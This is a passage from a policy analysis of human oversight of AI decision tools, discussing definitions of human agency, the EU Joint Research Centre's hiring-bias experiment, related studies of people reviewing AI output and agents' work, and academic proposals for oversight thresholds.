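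The AutoPractices definition is very close to NATO's. It describes human agency as the capacity to understand a system and foresee its effects, to decide "in a timely manner", and to act in a way that affects the system's use. NATO's HFM-330 similarly calls for "informed choices in sufficient time". AutoPractices, an academic toolkit, also leaves policymakers to develop their own concrete approaches.

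This similarity may reflect a real consensus among experts, but the experts also know one another. Richard Moyes of Article 36 and David McNeish, apparently the McNeish who later wrote with Boardman about NATO's work, both attended the 2019 workshop behind the SIPRI and ICRC report. Two of the report's four authors, Neil Davison and Netta Goussac, also contributed to the AutoPractices toolkit. The definitions are therefore similar partly because the same people helped to write them, so their agreement is weaker evidence that any of them is right. The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries funded the SIPRI and ICRC project, though the authors alone were responsible for its content.

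### The Commission's scientists test human oversight

The Joint Research Centre's experiment on human overseers is a better test of whether in-house bodies are lenient. The JRC serves the European Commission, which proposed the AI Act and its requirement for human oversight, so one might have expected it to find that oversight works.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a three-step experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and then decided how much to return to someone who had lent them money.

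The researchers trained AI models on these results to predict which applicants would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced their measured accuracy from over 91% to 84.5%.

That summer, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, for a total of almost 17,000 choices. Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Those with advice could see how the model graded each applicant and why, and those with the generic model were also warned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The researchers paid each professional according to how one of the chosen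 applicants had actually performed.

The professionals followed the fair and generic models about equally often, but neither very often. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

Human oversight still didn't prevent discrimination. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the bias against men disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. A slight influence was enough to have this effect because it pushed thousands of choices in the same direction. The professionals' own preferences also affected their decisions, about as much with AI as without it.

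Gaudeul and colleagues therefore diagnosed *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This is a problem for several tests that agencies use or plan. Colorado treats occasional decisions against the tool as evidence that a person made the decision, and these professionals went against the tool constantly. They might also have passed a test for automation bias, which the draft European standard includes. Neither test would have revealed that the tool had turned a preference for women into a preference for men.

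The experiment has limits. Nobody gave the professionals a duty to prevent discrimination, and they were paid for picking strong performers, so they resembled ordinary managers using a new tool more than the overseers in Article 14. Only a few euros were at stake. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, however, participants saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. A formal duty to be fair might help, but probably not if the employer's guidelines conflicted with that duty.

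### Whether the experiment changed any rule

The JRC did not soften these results in the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), which the EU's own publications office issued. The report observes that existing policies often assume human oversight will correct an AI's biases, and says the study "overturns that assumption". It calls for Article 14 to be turned into workable practices and for agencies to test the decisions made after a person has intervened, instead of testing only the AI beforehand.

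If in-house scientists simply protected their employer, the JRC probably wouldn't have published these unwelcome findings. But the Commission doesn't sell hiring software or depend on it to win a war, so the findings don't show that a defence laboratory would be equally frank. The JRC also published them as research, with a notice that they do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position, which is easier than refusing to approve a product.

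In January 2025, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* announced that the team hoped to inform future standards and guidelines. Five months later, the oversight instructions in the Commission's new standardisation request did not require anyone to test the combined decisions of people and AI. The draft standard of July 2026 includes a test for automation bias, but this is a different problem from the one the JRC found. No change in a published rule or standard appears to be credited to the JRC's experiment, though the Commission's guidelines on Article 14 could still use it.

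The JRC was strict about proof. It tested oversight by its results and reported that the oversight failed, but it had no power over the threshold or its enforcement. The Commission would seem strict about oversight if judged only by the experiment, and lenient if judged only by the request.

### What other experiments found

A University of Washington experiment, presented in October 2025, reached a similar conclusion. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that 528 Americans screened applicants for 16 kinds of job. In each round, they picked three of five men to interview. Four of the men were equally qualified, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the AI was severely biased towards one group, they chose the candidates it favoured about 90% of the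 time.

This 90% isn't directly comparable to the JRC's 55%. Someone who picked three of the four qualified men at random would include any one of them 75% of the time, so 90% may be closer to chance than it sounds, depending on how the researchers counted. Because the men were equally qualified, participants also lost nothing by following the AI. The JRC's professionals chose between people who differed in several ways, and they had strong views about which differences mattered.

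The American study also found that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations. An employer could use such a test in training, but most of the bias would remain. NIST, an in-house body, paid for this independent research, which is evidence against a safeguard that state guidance relies on. Yet NIST's own framework leaves organisations to assess their overseers against their own policies.

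Experiments on AI agents suggest that a better display doesn't necessarily make a better overseer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes three user studies in which people checked agents' work. With the usual long list of an agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate.

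An agency would pass the new display if it measured time, but would see no improvement if it counted missed errors. The extra confidence could even do harm if it made a supervisor less likely to ask a colleague. Most of the authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI agents, so this is another case of researchers publishing a result that didn't make their employer's products or their own design look good.

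*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of human judges who can see the output of an AI they know is usually, but not always, right. It found that it was hard to give these judges useful help. Overseers are often in the same position, because organisations seldom deploy a system that is usually wrong. A system's good record also gives them a sensible reason to stop checking.

### Do academics offer workable thresholds?

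Ben Green cites evidence that people make poor overseers, and also argues that requiring human oversight can legitimise a flawed algorithm. A government that wants to use a doubtful tool can promise that an official will review its output, which makes the tool easier to defend even if the official changes nothing. If the tool then harms someone, the official may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

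Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. The proposal sets no numerical threshold, but it would be stricter than most of the in-house rules because a lack of evidence would count against the system. The JRC's generic model would fail because the only available evidence shows that professionals did not stop it from discriminating.

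Few academics propose a threshold. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) praise the "constructive ambiguity" of "meaningful human control" for helping diplomats to talk, but aim to define the phrase more precisely. As Calvert explains, they later proposed rules in an "if-then" form. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will carry out its tasks, and the "then" part states what a person must do. One such rule might be that if a weapon attacks in a city, a person must select every target. An inspector could check compliance, but the rule wouldn't specify how long the person needs or how many wrong selections are tolerable.

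*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on overseeing AI consists largely of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, or of high-level frameworks and theories. Both are useful, but an official who needs a minimum review time for loan applications will rarely find one in either.

Academics have good reason not to set error limits, since how many errors society should tolerate isn't a scientific question, but less reason not to supply the measurements that would help someone choose those limits. If a study reported how many errors loan officers catch after ten seconds, thirty seconds and two minutes, an agency could choose a review time and defend it. The JRC and the universities have mostly compared one arrangement with another, which can show that a safeguard fails but not how much more of it would be enough.

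Green's strict burden of proof should also be compared with the alternative of not using AI. In the JRC's experiment, professionals who worked alone also discriminated, so refusing to use the AI would not have produced fair decisions. The group with the fair model came closest to fairness on gender, though that model was less accurate and the group often ignored its advice.
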